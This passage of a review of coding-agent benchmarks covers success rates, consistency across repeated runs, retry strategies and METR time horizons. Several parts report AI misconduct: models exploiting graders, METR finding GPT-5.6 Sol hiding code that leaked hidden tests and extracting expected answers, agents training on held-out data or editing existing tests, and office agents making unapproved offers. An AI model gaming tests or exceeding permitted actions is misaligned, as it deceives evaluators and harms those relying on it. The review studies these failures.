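*Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports results for 95 of the 100 tasks. Snorkel excluded the other five because at least one top model had passed them by exploiting the grader. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each achieved tasteful solves on 33 tasks (34.7%), but often on different ones. Only 13 tasks were solved by all three models, and 55 by at least one.

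Claude Opus 5 had a basic solve rate of 62.1%, or about 59 tasks, but roughly 26 of those solutions failed the extra standards because the judges found the code bloated or out of keeping with the project. Real maintainers might not agree with the judges. The models also date from July, and the bug-fixing tasks come from existing pull requests, so unlike with DeepSWE, a model could have seen some of the solutions in training.

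### Specialised and very long tasks

*MLOps-Bench*, a 2026 paper from Oracle by Tran, Patel and colleagues, tests whether agents can maintain machine-learning systems. Typical tasks include making a service reject malformed data before it makes a prediction and adding an alert for when a model's accuracy drops. For 31 public repositories, the researchers used AI to write 212 new tasks, each with a working solution, a plausible but faulty one and a set of tests. They kept a task only if its tests distinguished the two solutions.

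The best of six agents, Codex with GPT-5.5, completed 31.2% of the tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from 25.0% to 43.1%. It passed 68.7% of the 1,299 individual tests. However, 736 of those tests check that existing behaviour still works, and an agent that changed nothing should pass nearly all of them, for a score of about 57%. This weakens Tran and colleagues' interpretation of the gap between 31.2% and 68.7% as a sign of substantial partial progress.

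The models that Tran and colleagues tested are all old now, and newer ones would probably do better. The tasks are also artificial, and Tran and colleagues acknowledge that these may be more explicit than real requests. Annotators checked the tests for ten randomly chosen tasks and judged that nine sets covered the stated requirements. They also checked ten agent-written patches and judged them all to be valid alternatives to the reference solution.

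Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes 34 much longer tasks, such as rewriting the version-control program git in the language Zig, decoding speech from brain recordings, or training a weather-forecasting model. An agent may spend up to 20 hours on each. Each run receives a score between 0 and 100%, and a model's overall score is the average over five runs of every task. A model could therefore score 40% without finishing a single task, so FrontierSWE scores are not directly comparable to DeepSWE's, which count completed changes.

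### Why the scores differ so much

GPT-5.6 Sol has results on five of these tests, which makes it a convenient example:

| Test | Code | Request | Grading | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Public, with published fixes | Detailed, with a list of requirements | Tests | 95.5% |
| DeepSWE | Public, with unpublished solutions | Median of 273 words | Purpose-written tests | 70.6% |
| Senior SWE-Bench | From existing pull requests | Short, conversational | Tests and quality standards | 34.7% |
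| Real-SWE | Private | Short, with details left in the code | Purpose-written tests | 16.2% |
| Change2Task's private tasks | Private | Often little more than a title | Tests | 11% |

The harness and reasoning settings also changed from test to test, so the table can't isolate the effect of any one feature. But some of the explanations are better supported than others.

The detail in a request clearly affects scores, which are highest where the agent gets a list of requirements and lowest where it gets little more than a title. But Sol scored 54 points lower on Real-SWE than on DeepSWE, even though Specific Labs considers its requests about as detailed as DeepSWE's. Something else must account for most of that gap.

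Private code seems to explain only part of the gap between DeepSWE and Real-SWE. In the original SWE-Bench Pro, Deng and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% on the public tasks to 17.8% on the commercial ones, a loss of about a fifth. GPT-5 lost more than a third. Losses of that size would lower Sol's 70.6% on DeepSWE to roughly 45 to 55%, still far above the 16.2% on Real-SWE, though these models are old and the comparison is rough. Real-SWE's tasks may also be harder, because they involve company-specific rules and several connected services. With only ten tasks, bad luck could explain some of the gap too.

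The way a benchmark's makers choose its tasks can change an agent's score even if the agent stays the same. Suppose an agent solves 140 of 200 tasks, or 70%. If the makers want a harder test and keep the 60 tasks it failed plus 40 that it solved, its score drops to 40%. Some real benchmarks also favor difficult tasks. Toptal selected the tasks in ExpertCrowd-SWE because current models found them difficult, and the main score in Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* entry covers only the 100 hardest of 150 tasks. A low score on such a test shows that some tasks are still difficult for agents, but it is a poor estimate of how often they fail at ordinary work.

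Strict grading lowers scores further. FrontierCode comes from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, and grades patches with tests and with criteria written by project maintainers. A patch that fails any essential criterion scores zero. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) raised the standards and made the tasks bigger, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines on average. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped from 54.6% to 45.5%, Grok 4.7 from 47.6% to 28.6%, and Cognition's own SWE-2 from 50.0% to 23.9%. Because the grading and the task size changed together, it is impossible to say how much of the drop came from each.

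Results have not changed much with newer models. In late November, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) reported scores on the new version of 47.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 46.2% for Gemini 4 Neon and 43.8% for GPT-6.2 Sol. These scores average partial marks, so the share of changes that met every criterion could be lower.

The harness usually matters less. Dan and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses on SWE-Bench Pro V2. The gap between the best and worst harness was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3 and 1.7 for Kimi K3, but 7.5 for a weaker model, Inkling. The difference was much larger on MLOps-Bench, where GPT-5.5 completed 31.2% of the tasks in Codex and 16.9% in a basic harness that, according to Tran and colleagues, could not browse the code, run tests or repair mistakes. A reasonable harness seems to be enough on well-specified tasks, but agents complete far fewer tasks when they can't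 test and revise their work.

### Which changes succeed most and least often

Agents do best on changes to public projects where the request states the required behaviour in detail. Even the open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved more than 95% of the repaired SWE-Bench Pro tasks in every harness Dan and colleagues tried. DeepSWE shows that agents can also make changes of several hundred lines with no published solution, though they fail roughly one time in four.

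The size of a change probably doesn't decide the outcome on its own. In MLOps-Bench, coding agents did best on monitoring and on tasks that connect several stages of a machine-learning system, such as passing information from training to the service that makes predictions. They did worse on preparing a model's input data and on running the prediction service. These differences are rough because there are only about 30 tasks of each kind. In 57% of Codex's failures, the code did the wrong thing or only part of the right thing. Another 21% involved broken or missing imports, and only 3% were syntax errors.

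A model can still fail completely on features with many interacting rules. *RealSWE* (2026), a separate project from DeepSWE, looked for DeepSWE tasks to rewrite as realistic user requests and found only 19 suitable ones, all of them feature requests. DeepSeek V4 Pro-preview, the strongest of the four models in the study, solved none of them even with the original, detailed instructions. Newer models may well solve some, but an agent with a good average score can still fail a particular group of tasks almost every time.

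The newest models still fail more often than they succeed when they work in code they have not seen that also follows rules specific to one company, as in the billing task, although this evidence comes from a small number of tasks. The agent has to discover those rules from the code and the connected services, and missing one is enough to fail the whole task. Some specialised work in public code is even harder. On the most difficult ExpertCrowd-SWE task, which asks for a new output format in a compiler, all seven models earned less than 3% of the available credit.

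## Does an agent that succeeds once succeed again?

An agent that succeeds once often fails on another attempt, at least on difficult tasks. In the benchmark ExpertCrowd-SWE, Claude Opus 5.5 fully completed 47 of the 100 tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 9 in all five. An average score doesn't show this inconsistency, and two agents with the same average can differ a great deal in how safely a person can hand work to them. Repeated attempts can help because one may succeed where another failed, but only if a person or a tool can recognise the successful one.

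### Pass rate, pass@k and pass^k

The pass rate is the share of runs that succeed, and it estimates the chance that a single attempt at a typical task works. Two other measures describe several attempts at the same task:

- Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds.
- Pass^k is the chance that all k runs succeed.

If an agent solves a task with probability p, and its runs are independent, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. Researchers work these out for each task and then average them over the benchmark. Because the averaging comes last, agents with the same pass rate can get very different results. Take three imaginary agents, all with a pass rate of 80%:

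| How the agent reaches 80% | Pass@3 | Pass^3 |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 80% of the time on every task | 99.2% | 51.2% |
| Always succeeds on half the tasks, and 60% of the time on the rest | 96.8% | 60.8% |
| Always succeeds on 80% of the tasks, and never on the rest | 80.0% | 80.0% |

An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task has a pass^3, the share of tasks completed three times in a row, of 0.8³ = 51.2%. An agent that always solves half the tasks and solves the other half 60% of the time has the same 80% pass rate, but its pass^3 is 60.8%, the average of 100% and 0.6³ = 21.6%. With an 80% pass rate, pass^3 can be anywhere from 51.2% to 80%, and it reaches 80% when the agent always solves the same tasks. That agent is probably the easiest to work with, because users can learn which tasks to keep for themselves.

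Pass^k measures repeated attempts at one task, not a week of varied work. Given three different tasks picked at random, any of these agents would have a 51.2% chance of succeeding at all three.

Real agents show the same pattern. *AM-Bench* (2026) tests agents on requests that leave something unclear. When the unclear part was a constraint on the solution, GLM-5.3 and a GPT Sol model each solved 49.0% of tasks in at least one of three runs. But GLM-5.3 solved only 31.3% in all three runs, and the Sol model solved 25.5%.

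Researchers have to estimate an agent's true success rate p on a task from a limited number of runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) estimates pass^k as the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. If an agent succeeds in four of five runs, four of the ten possible groups of three contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 40%. Cubing 4/5 would give 51%, but that method overestimates pass^3 on average.

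### ExpertCrowd-SWE: 100 hard tasks, five attempts each

For ExpertCrowd-SWE, Vrdoljak and colleagues had engineers from Toptal's freelance marketplace write change requests for projects they knew well. The engineers could not use bugs that already had a public fix. The final 100 tasks came from 17 engineers and cover 87 open-source projects in 11 languages. The requests run from 39 to 768 words, with a median of 148, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines.

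Unlike SWE-bench, ExpertCrowd-SWE gives partial credit, using a list of criteria whose weights add up to 1. Most criteria are automatic checks of how the software behaves, and judgments by AI models carry less than 1% of the total weight. There are also two kinds of rule for things a maintainer would insist on:

- A blocker is a criterion the change must meet. If it fails, the run cannot score above a cap, for example 0.60.
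- A gate is a condition with no weight of its own, such as leaving the project's existing tests untouched. If it fails, the run scores zero. Fourteen tasks have gates.

Write cᵢ for the run's result on criterion i, from 0 to 1, wᵢ for that criterion's weight, and κ for the task's cap. The score is then:

- 0, if any gate fails;
- the smaller of Σwᵢcᵢ and κ, if the gates pass but a blocker fails;
- Σwᵢcᵢ, otherwise.

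As an invented example, suppose a task asks for a way to cancel jobs in a queue. Cancelled jobs must not start (weight 0.4), running jobs must stop cleanly (0.3), a cancellation must survive a restart (0.2), and the status page must show it (0.1). The restart criterion is a blocker with a cap of 0.60, and a gate protects the existing tests. An agent makes five attempts:

| Attempt | What went wrong | Σwᵢcᵢ | Score |
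|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | Nothing | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | Status page not updated | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | Cancellation lost on restart | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 5 | Agent edited the existing tests | 1.0 | 0 |

The average is 70%, although the agent finished the job properly only twice in five attempts.

Vrdoljak and colleagues checked each grader before using it. The reference solution had to score 1.0, while the untouched project and a change that only added a comment had to score 0. For 35 tasks, they also confirmed that the grader accepted a different correct solution, and for 30 tasks, they confirmed that it rejected a solution that cheated. These checks should catch many of the faults that auditors found in SWE-Bench Pro, but an independent audit of the graders is still only planned.

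Seven models were each run five times on every task in October 2026. Gemini 3.8 Flash had no valid run on one task, which leaves 3,495 scored runs.

| Model | Average score | Runs with full credit | Tasks with full credit at least once in five | Tasks with full credit all five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% | 25 | 1 |
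| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% | 9 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | 1.0% | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 3.0% | 9 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | 1.0% | 4 | 0 |

Opus 5.5 has a higher average than GPT-6 Astra, but its 3.6-point lead could easily be chance (p = 0.20). The two differ more in consistency. Astra solved 15.0% of tasks all five times, and 23.4% of its runs succeeded, so 64% of its successful runs (15.0 / 23.4) were on tasks it solved all five times. For Opus, the figure is 34% (9.0 / 26.6). A success by Astra is therefore better evidence that it would succeed again.

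Fable 5.1's overall score varied less between sets of runs than any other model's (±0.4 points), but its scores on individual tasks varied the most. These differences cancelled out over 100 tasks, so a steady average doesn't mean the model will reliably complete a particular task.

An agent can also fail the same task every time. On a task about cancelling jobs in the Go library Asynq, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.6 scored zero on all five runs, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which ranked near the bottom overall, averaged 75.6%.

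There are a few reasons not to apply these numbers to everyday work:

- Selecting the tasks for difficulty removed many that an agent would solve every time, so the benchmark probably overstates how erratic agents are on ordinary requests.
- Toptal earns money from human experts and so has some commercial interest in a test that AI finds difficult. Outsiders can check the 24 public tasks, but not the other 76.
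- Runs that hit a limit on steps or output did not count, and the researchers ran them again. This happened 27 times with Opus 5.5 and 55 times with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and never with Astra. A user would probably call such a run a failure. If all 27 had scored zero, the Opus average would be about 64%, level with Astra.

### SWE Atlas: questions, tests and refactoring

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) is a Scale AI benchmark suite that covers work other than fixing issues. Each agent attempted each of the 284 tasks three times: 124 questions about how a codebase behaves, 90 requests to write tests, and 70 refactorings. An expert wrote a checklist for each task, and an AI judge marked each item. A run passed only if it met every mandatory item and passed any automatic tests.

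One task is to explain why the email service SimpleLogin sometimes forwards replies to the wrong user. GPT-5.4 started the application, created two contacts with the same reply address, and reproduced the fault. But the run failed because GPT-5.4 never tried a reply that matched no contact, which was on the checklist. Grading this strict makes results less repeatable, because one forgotten check can fail a run.

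GPT-5.4 in Codex passed 43.5% of its runs and passed 29.2% of tasks all three times (pass^3). Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code had the same pass^3 and a slightly lower pass rate, 41.9%. If GPT-5.4 had the same 43.5% chance on each task, its pass^3 would be only 8%, so it must be solving some tasks reliably and others hardly ever. About two thirds of its successful runs were on tasks it passed every time, compared with under half for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had a 31.6% pass rate and a 14.4% pass^3.

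*SWE Atlas is Complete* (Siegel, 2026) reports that, across the suite, models were two to three times as likely to pass a task at least once in three attempts as to pass it on all three. The AI judge does not seem to be the main cause of this inconsistency. When Raghavendra and colleagues had it mark 30 answers five times each, its marks varied on about 4 of the 510 checklist items.

Newer models score higher. Siegel reported in May that no system had crossed 50%, but on Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* leaderboards, Claude Opus 5 now leads on code questions with 63.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 on test writing with 67.0%. The leaderboards give only averages, so they don't show whether consistency also improved.

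Some evidence comes from other kinds of work. *CoworkerBench* (2026) gives agents office tasks alongside simulated colleagues. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models, solved 68.2% of the tasks on a single run. On the 94 tasks with three scored runs, it succeeded at least once on 84.0% but every time on only 50.0%. In half of the 32 tasks with mixed results, a failing run did something the task prohibited, such as making an offer nobody had approved. That is worse than an unfinished task for someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised. On 17 scientific programming tasks in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 5 had the best pass^3 (the chance that three runs all succeed), at 78.8%. It's hard to tell from such different tests whether reliability is catching up with ability.

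### One task, 584 runs

A few runs per task can show that results vary, but not how they are distributed. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) reports 584 runs of a single task. The agent gets a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and may run up to 40 experiments to improve it. The researchers then score the result on a million flights that the agent never saw. The score, AUC, is the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The starting program scores 0.7148.

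They first tried six harnesses with six open-weight models, three runs each. They then ran three of the harnesses (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) 52 times with each of two models, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash. Finally, they repeated the 156 GLM-5.3 Flash runs with the larger GLM-5.3.

Nearly every run improved the program, but the size of the improvement depended more on which run a team happened to get than on which pairing of harness and model it had chosen. The averages of the six pairings differed by at most 0.0095, while runs of a typical pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared three-run averages of two pairings that used the same model, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28 to 44% of the time. Switching from GLM-5.3 Flash to GLM-5.3 gave a clear average gain of 0.0091, but when one run of each was compared, the smaller model still did better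 28% of the time.

The exact sizes come from one machine-learning task with open-weight models and probably do not carry over to other work, such as web development. The same programs kept only a third of their improvement when tested on flights from the following year.

### How many runs does it take to tell two agents apart?

The answer depends on the size of the difference and on the spread between runs. With a standard deviation s between runs and a true difference d between two agents, a common approximation for the number of runs needed of each is

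16 × s² / d²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. For GLM-5.3 against GLM-5.3 Flash, s is 0.0104 and d is 0.0091, which gives about 21 runs. Bjarnason and colleagues did a similar calculation for SWE-bench Verified after collecting 60,000 runs from three open-weight models in two harnesses.

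| Difference to detect | Runs needed of each agent |
|---|---|
| Flight task: GLM-5.3 or GLM-5.3 Flash | 21 |
| Flight task: two harnesses on GLM-5.3 | 39 |
| Flight task: two harnesses on GLM-5.3 Flash | 113 |
| SWE-bench Verified: 10 points | 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified: 5 points | 2 |
| SWE-bench Verified: 2 points | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified: 1 point | 36 |

Each run in the SWE-bench rows is an attempt at all 500 tasks, so much of the luck on individual tasks averages out. But an agent's best and worst scores across ten runs still differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. If a company runs each model once and announces a two-point gain, the gain may be noise.

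As with Real-SWE's ten tasks, running the agents more times does not reduce the error that comes from the choice of tasks. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, reruns moved the averages by at most about 2 points either way, but Vrdoljak and colleagues estimate that a different, equally reasonable set of 100 tasks could move them by 3 to 5 points.

### Why identical runs end differently

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and then usually draws one at random. That token becomes part of the text the model reads at the next step, so a small early difference can grow. In the runs that Bjarnason and colleagues compared, two attempts at the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of the text.

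One example is a Django task that asks for a way to loop over the pages of a `Paginator` object. Two runs of the model Qwen3-32B began with the same 93 tokens. The first continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the second with "Let me check the Django source code". In the first run, the agent searched a single file, put the new method in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax. In the second, it searched the whole directory, read more of the code, found the right place and passed.

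These two runs were at temperature 0, a setting that always picks the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. It doesn't make an agent repeatable, because the servers that run the model process requests in changing batches, and rounding differs slightly each time. At temperature 0, runs diverged later, but their scores varied just as much. The setting also cut one model's pass rate from 31.4% to 20.4%, which suggests that some randomness helps an agent find solutions.

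Some variation between runs comes from outside the model. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) lists live databases, search indexes, clocks, external services and human replies. An agent that consults any of these can get different inputs on each run unless someone freezes them. Companies that host models can also change the software behind a model's name without notice.

Which early differences matter seems to depend on the task. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026) compares repeated attempts to diagnose 120 bugs in distributed systems, where several computers work together, and finds that a fair number of attempts start reading in different parts of the code. When the evidence for a bug is weak, where the agent starts can determine which explanation it ends up defending. In *SWE-Trail* (2026), an AI model compared a successful and an unsuccessful run on the same issue and, in 44 cases, identified the earliest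 difference that mattered. The difference was in what the agent thought the cause was, how it wrote the fix or how it checked the fix, and never in where it looked in the code. Perhaps ordinary issues mostly point to the right code, whereas failures spread over several machines don't.

In *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026), three older models each ran twice on SWE-bench Pro with the same setup. The two runs had the same outcome on 80 to 88% of tasks, depending on the model.

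*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) argues that a consistent agent should be predictable in its outcomes, the path it takes and the resources it uses. Cost, at least, is not predictable. In one of Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's pairings, three identical runs cost $0.24, $0.47 and $1.09.

### When is it worth trying again?

Several attempts give an agent more chances to be right, and pass@k measures how much those chances could help. But pass@k assumes that the user always picks a successful attempt when there is one. A user who picks at random gets only the ordinary pass rate, however many attempts the agent makes.

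If the hidden grader were used to pick the best of five attempts, average scores on ExpertCrowd-SWE would rise from 67.3% to 80.9% for Claude Opus 5.5, from 63.7% to 71.4% for GPT-6 Astra and from 46.5% to 66.7% for Fable 5.1. Vrdoljak and colleagues conclude that someone who can check several attempts should prefer Opus, which fully solves more tasks at least once, while someone who needs a single attempt to be right should value Astra's consistency.

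Real users don't have the hidden grader, so the important question is how close another chooser can get. The answer varies a lot, as two experiments with eight attempts per task on SWE-bench Verified show:

| Model that made the attempts | One attempt | Best of eight, automatic chooser | Best of eight, perfect chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 67.0% | 76.4% | 79.0% |
| SWT-32B, good chooser | 55.0% | 68.2% | not given |
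| SWT-32B, two weaker choosers | 55.0% | 59.4% and 59.6% | not given |

The GPT-5.4 nano result comes from *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026), where AI critics judged each patch and then compared the remaining ones in pairs, which captured 78% of the possible gain. The other results are from *SWE-World* (2026), where the good chooser was a model trained to predict each patch's test report. With a weaker chooser, most of the benefit of the same eight attempts disappeared.

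An automatic chooser can also write its own tests. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a checker that reads only the issue and, if needed, the code, then writes short scripts that should fail before the fix and pass after it. If a patch passes them all and breaks nothing else, the checker rates it as promising, but never as solved. When the checker cannot write a usable script, it caps the patch's score, since passing the existing tests does not prove the agent fixed anything.

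AI judges that only read the code are more fragile. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) reviews earlier studies and finds that the judges' decisions change with the model, the task format and the wording of the prompt. Using a poor judge can be worse than using none. On a set of science questions, *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) found that perfect choices would have added only about 3 points, and predicted that letting a model choose would lower the score.

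The flight-delay task is close to ideal for retrying, because a program can score every attempt on data set aside for that purpose. Keeping the best of three attempts raised the median result from 0.7412 to 0.7493, and keeping the best of ten raised it to 0.7548. At list prices, three attempts cost roughly $2 and ten about $8. Most of the benefit came from avoiding a bad run. Even on this task, the highest score was not a reliable guide. In 10 of the 312 runs in the main experiment, the agent's program broke the task's data rules, for instance by training on the data meant for checking, and the seven highest scores all came from those runs. At that rate, a team making ten attempts has more than a one-in-four chance that at least one breaks the rules, and that attempt may well have the best score. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka therefore advise rejecting the attempts that break the rules before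 ranking the rest.

Retrying does little where an agent fails for the same reason each time. *CWE-bench* (2026) tests agents on repairing security vulnerabilities. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 67.1% of the 250 tasks in an average attempt and 79.2% in at least one of four attempts. If it had a 67.1% chance of solving every task, four attempts would have solved nearly 99% of them, so most of its failures must come from tasks it rarely or never solves. On the long tasks of *LoopsBench* (2026), three attempts raised the share solved from 25.0% to only 26.8% for Claude Opus 4.7, and from 21.4% to 23.2% for GPT-5.5.

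Often a person will choose among the agent's patches, and the time saved will then depend on how quickly they can tell a good patch from a bad one. Trying three patches takes minutes if the bug is easy to reproduce. For a request like Real-SWE's billing task, the reviewer has to know the company's own rules to notice that a patch missed one. An AI checker given only the request would probably miss the same rule as the agent.

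## How does success change as tasks get longer?

Success falls gradually as tasks get longer. In February 2026 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% chance of completing a software task that takes a human expert about an hour, and a 50% chance of completing one that takes about 14.5 hours. The newest models can complete longer tasks, though METR can no longer measure precisely how long. Length is only part of what makes a task hard. An agent can build a software library from a complete specification and still fail at a short change that depends on decisions other people made earlier.

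### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model completes with a stated probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation works it out:

1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt each task as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. If two people need one hour and four hours, the task counts as two hours long.
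2. The agent attempts each task six times. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores them. People then review suspicious runs for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

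The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of human time. If t is the human time and T is the 50% horizon, the chance of success is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^k)

where k sets how steeply success falls with length. A horizon of two hours doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do.

### What the gap between 50% and 80% means for delegating work

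METR's February estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. Those two points are enough to fix the curve, with k at about 0.53, and the rest can be read from it:

| Time the task takes a human expert | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 90% |
| 1 hour 3 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 8 hours | 58% |
| 14 hours 30 minutes | 50% |
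| 40 hours | 37% |

Someone who hands over ten separate one-hour tasks should expect about eight good results, and the chance that all ten are good is only about 11%. The time saved depends on how long checking takes. If checking each result takes c hours and the person does the whole task by hand after a failure, the expected saving per task is p × t − c hours, where p is the chance of success and t is the number of hours the task takes by hand.

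If an agent has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task and checking its work takes 15 minutes, delegating the task saves 33 minutes on average. For a 14.5-hour task with a 50% chance of success and a two-hour check, the average saving is a little over five hours, so delegating can be well worthwhile even at those odds. But if the reviewer needs eight hours to understand the change, delegating loses time on average. These estimates assume that the check catches every failure.

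Like pass rates, the predicted chances of success are averages over different tasks. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the metric, a model's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, was roughly one-fifth of its 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon was about 14 times the 80% horizon. One noisy estimate doesn't establish a trend, but when the gap is this wide, the usually quoted 50% horizon is a weaker guide to which tasks a model can complete reliably.

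### Why the newest models are hard to measure

The February figure for Opus 4.6 changed after METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting on 3 March. Two days later, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, put the 50% horizon at about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

Long horizons are hard to measure mainly because the suite has too few hard tasks. When METR (2026) released the current version in January, it had 31 tasks longer than eight hours. METR had timed humans on only five of them and estimated the length of the rest. A model that solves most of the suite fails too few tasks to show clearly where its limit is. The curve of success against task length is also shallow, so a small change in the success rate moves the horizon a lot. If Opus 4.6 had succeeded on 55% of 14.5-hour tasks instead of 50%, and the curve had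 been equally steep, its horizon would have been about 21 hours. Since May, METR has labelled all measurements above 16 hours on this suite unreliable.

Cheating also makes time horizons harder to estimate. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same basic harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted runs with cheating. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's summary before publication.

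METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, evaluated public models on abilities that matter for AI research. The suite now includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer to finish. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon of the best models doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The 2025 paper found a doubling time of about seven months.

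The interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, so "a working week" is best treated as a rough figure. It is presumably Astra's 50% horizon. If Astra's 80% horizon were shorter than that by the same factor as Opus 4.6's, it would be about three hours.

Models did much worse on the new tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two. METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task is ordinary software engineering, but engineers also make choices whose quality no program can check, such as which design to adopt.

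### METR's own account of the limits

METR itself warns against several common readings of the metric, and its objections come with partial answers.

The first limit is that the people who set the human times knew little about the code beforehand, whereas an engineer usually knows the project already. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. This is fair to the agent, which also starts without context, but it means that an eight-hour horizon doesn't cover what an experienced team member does in a day.

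The tasks are also tidier than most jobs because they are self-contained, have clear criteria for success and rarely involve other people. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of with automatic tests. It also expects time horizons to differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of work. It has found similar exponential growth in other fields, which supports the trend but not any particular number of hours.

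Thomas Kwa of METR clarified in one of METR's *Notes* in January 2026 that people can't safely delegate every task shorter than a model's 50% horizon, because some work that is critical or hard to check is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. METR expects that horizon to grow at a similar rate to the others. But it would start much lower, so the length of tasks that models can do dependably would stay far below the headline figure for a long time.

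Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Tasks hardly got harder for AI as human time rose from about 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

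### The case against the METR graph

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the metric is too flawed to support any meaningful conclusion. The criticism targets the original 2025 suite, and its strongest part concerns the time humans took on the tasks. Each task had about three successful attempts, mostly by people METR's staff knew. METR paid them by the hour, so slow work could earn more. It also offered bonuses for success and speed, but only the fastest person on a task got the speed bonus. On some issues from METR's own code, the engineers who maintained it were 5 to 18 times faster than the hired experts.

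If that last comparison held generally, Opus 4.6's 14.5 hours would shrink by a factor of 5 to 18, to between 48 minutes and about 3 hours for an engineer who knows the code. But the comparison covers only a few issues in code those engineers knew, and METR already describes its figures as times for people without context. The criticism therefore weakens the claim that an agent can do 14 hours of an experienced engineer's work more than it weakens the measurement.

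METR replies that the trend in time horizons matters more than their absolute length. A tenfold error equals 3.3 doublings, so models would reach a given horizon about 23 months later at the 2025 paper's pace, or 12 months later at the November pace. Witkin answers that this holds only if the error is the same at every task length. Experts might cut the time for long tasks by a much larger factor than for short ones, in which case true growth would be slower than measured.

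A later analysis tested part of this. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the horizons. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were shakier:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the horizons |
|---|---|
| Include uncertainty in the human times | Confidence intervals 14% wider |
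| Assume a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people | Up or down by a factor of 2.3 |
| Take failed human attempts into account | 28 to 47% longer |

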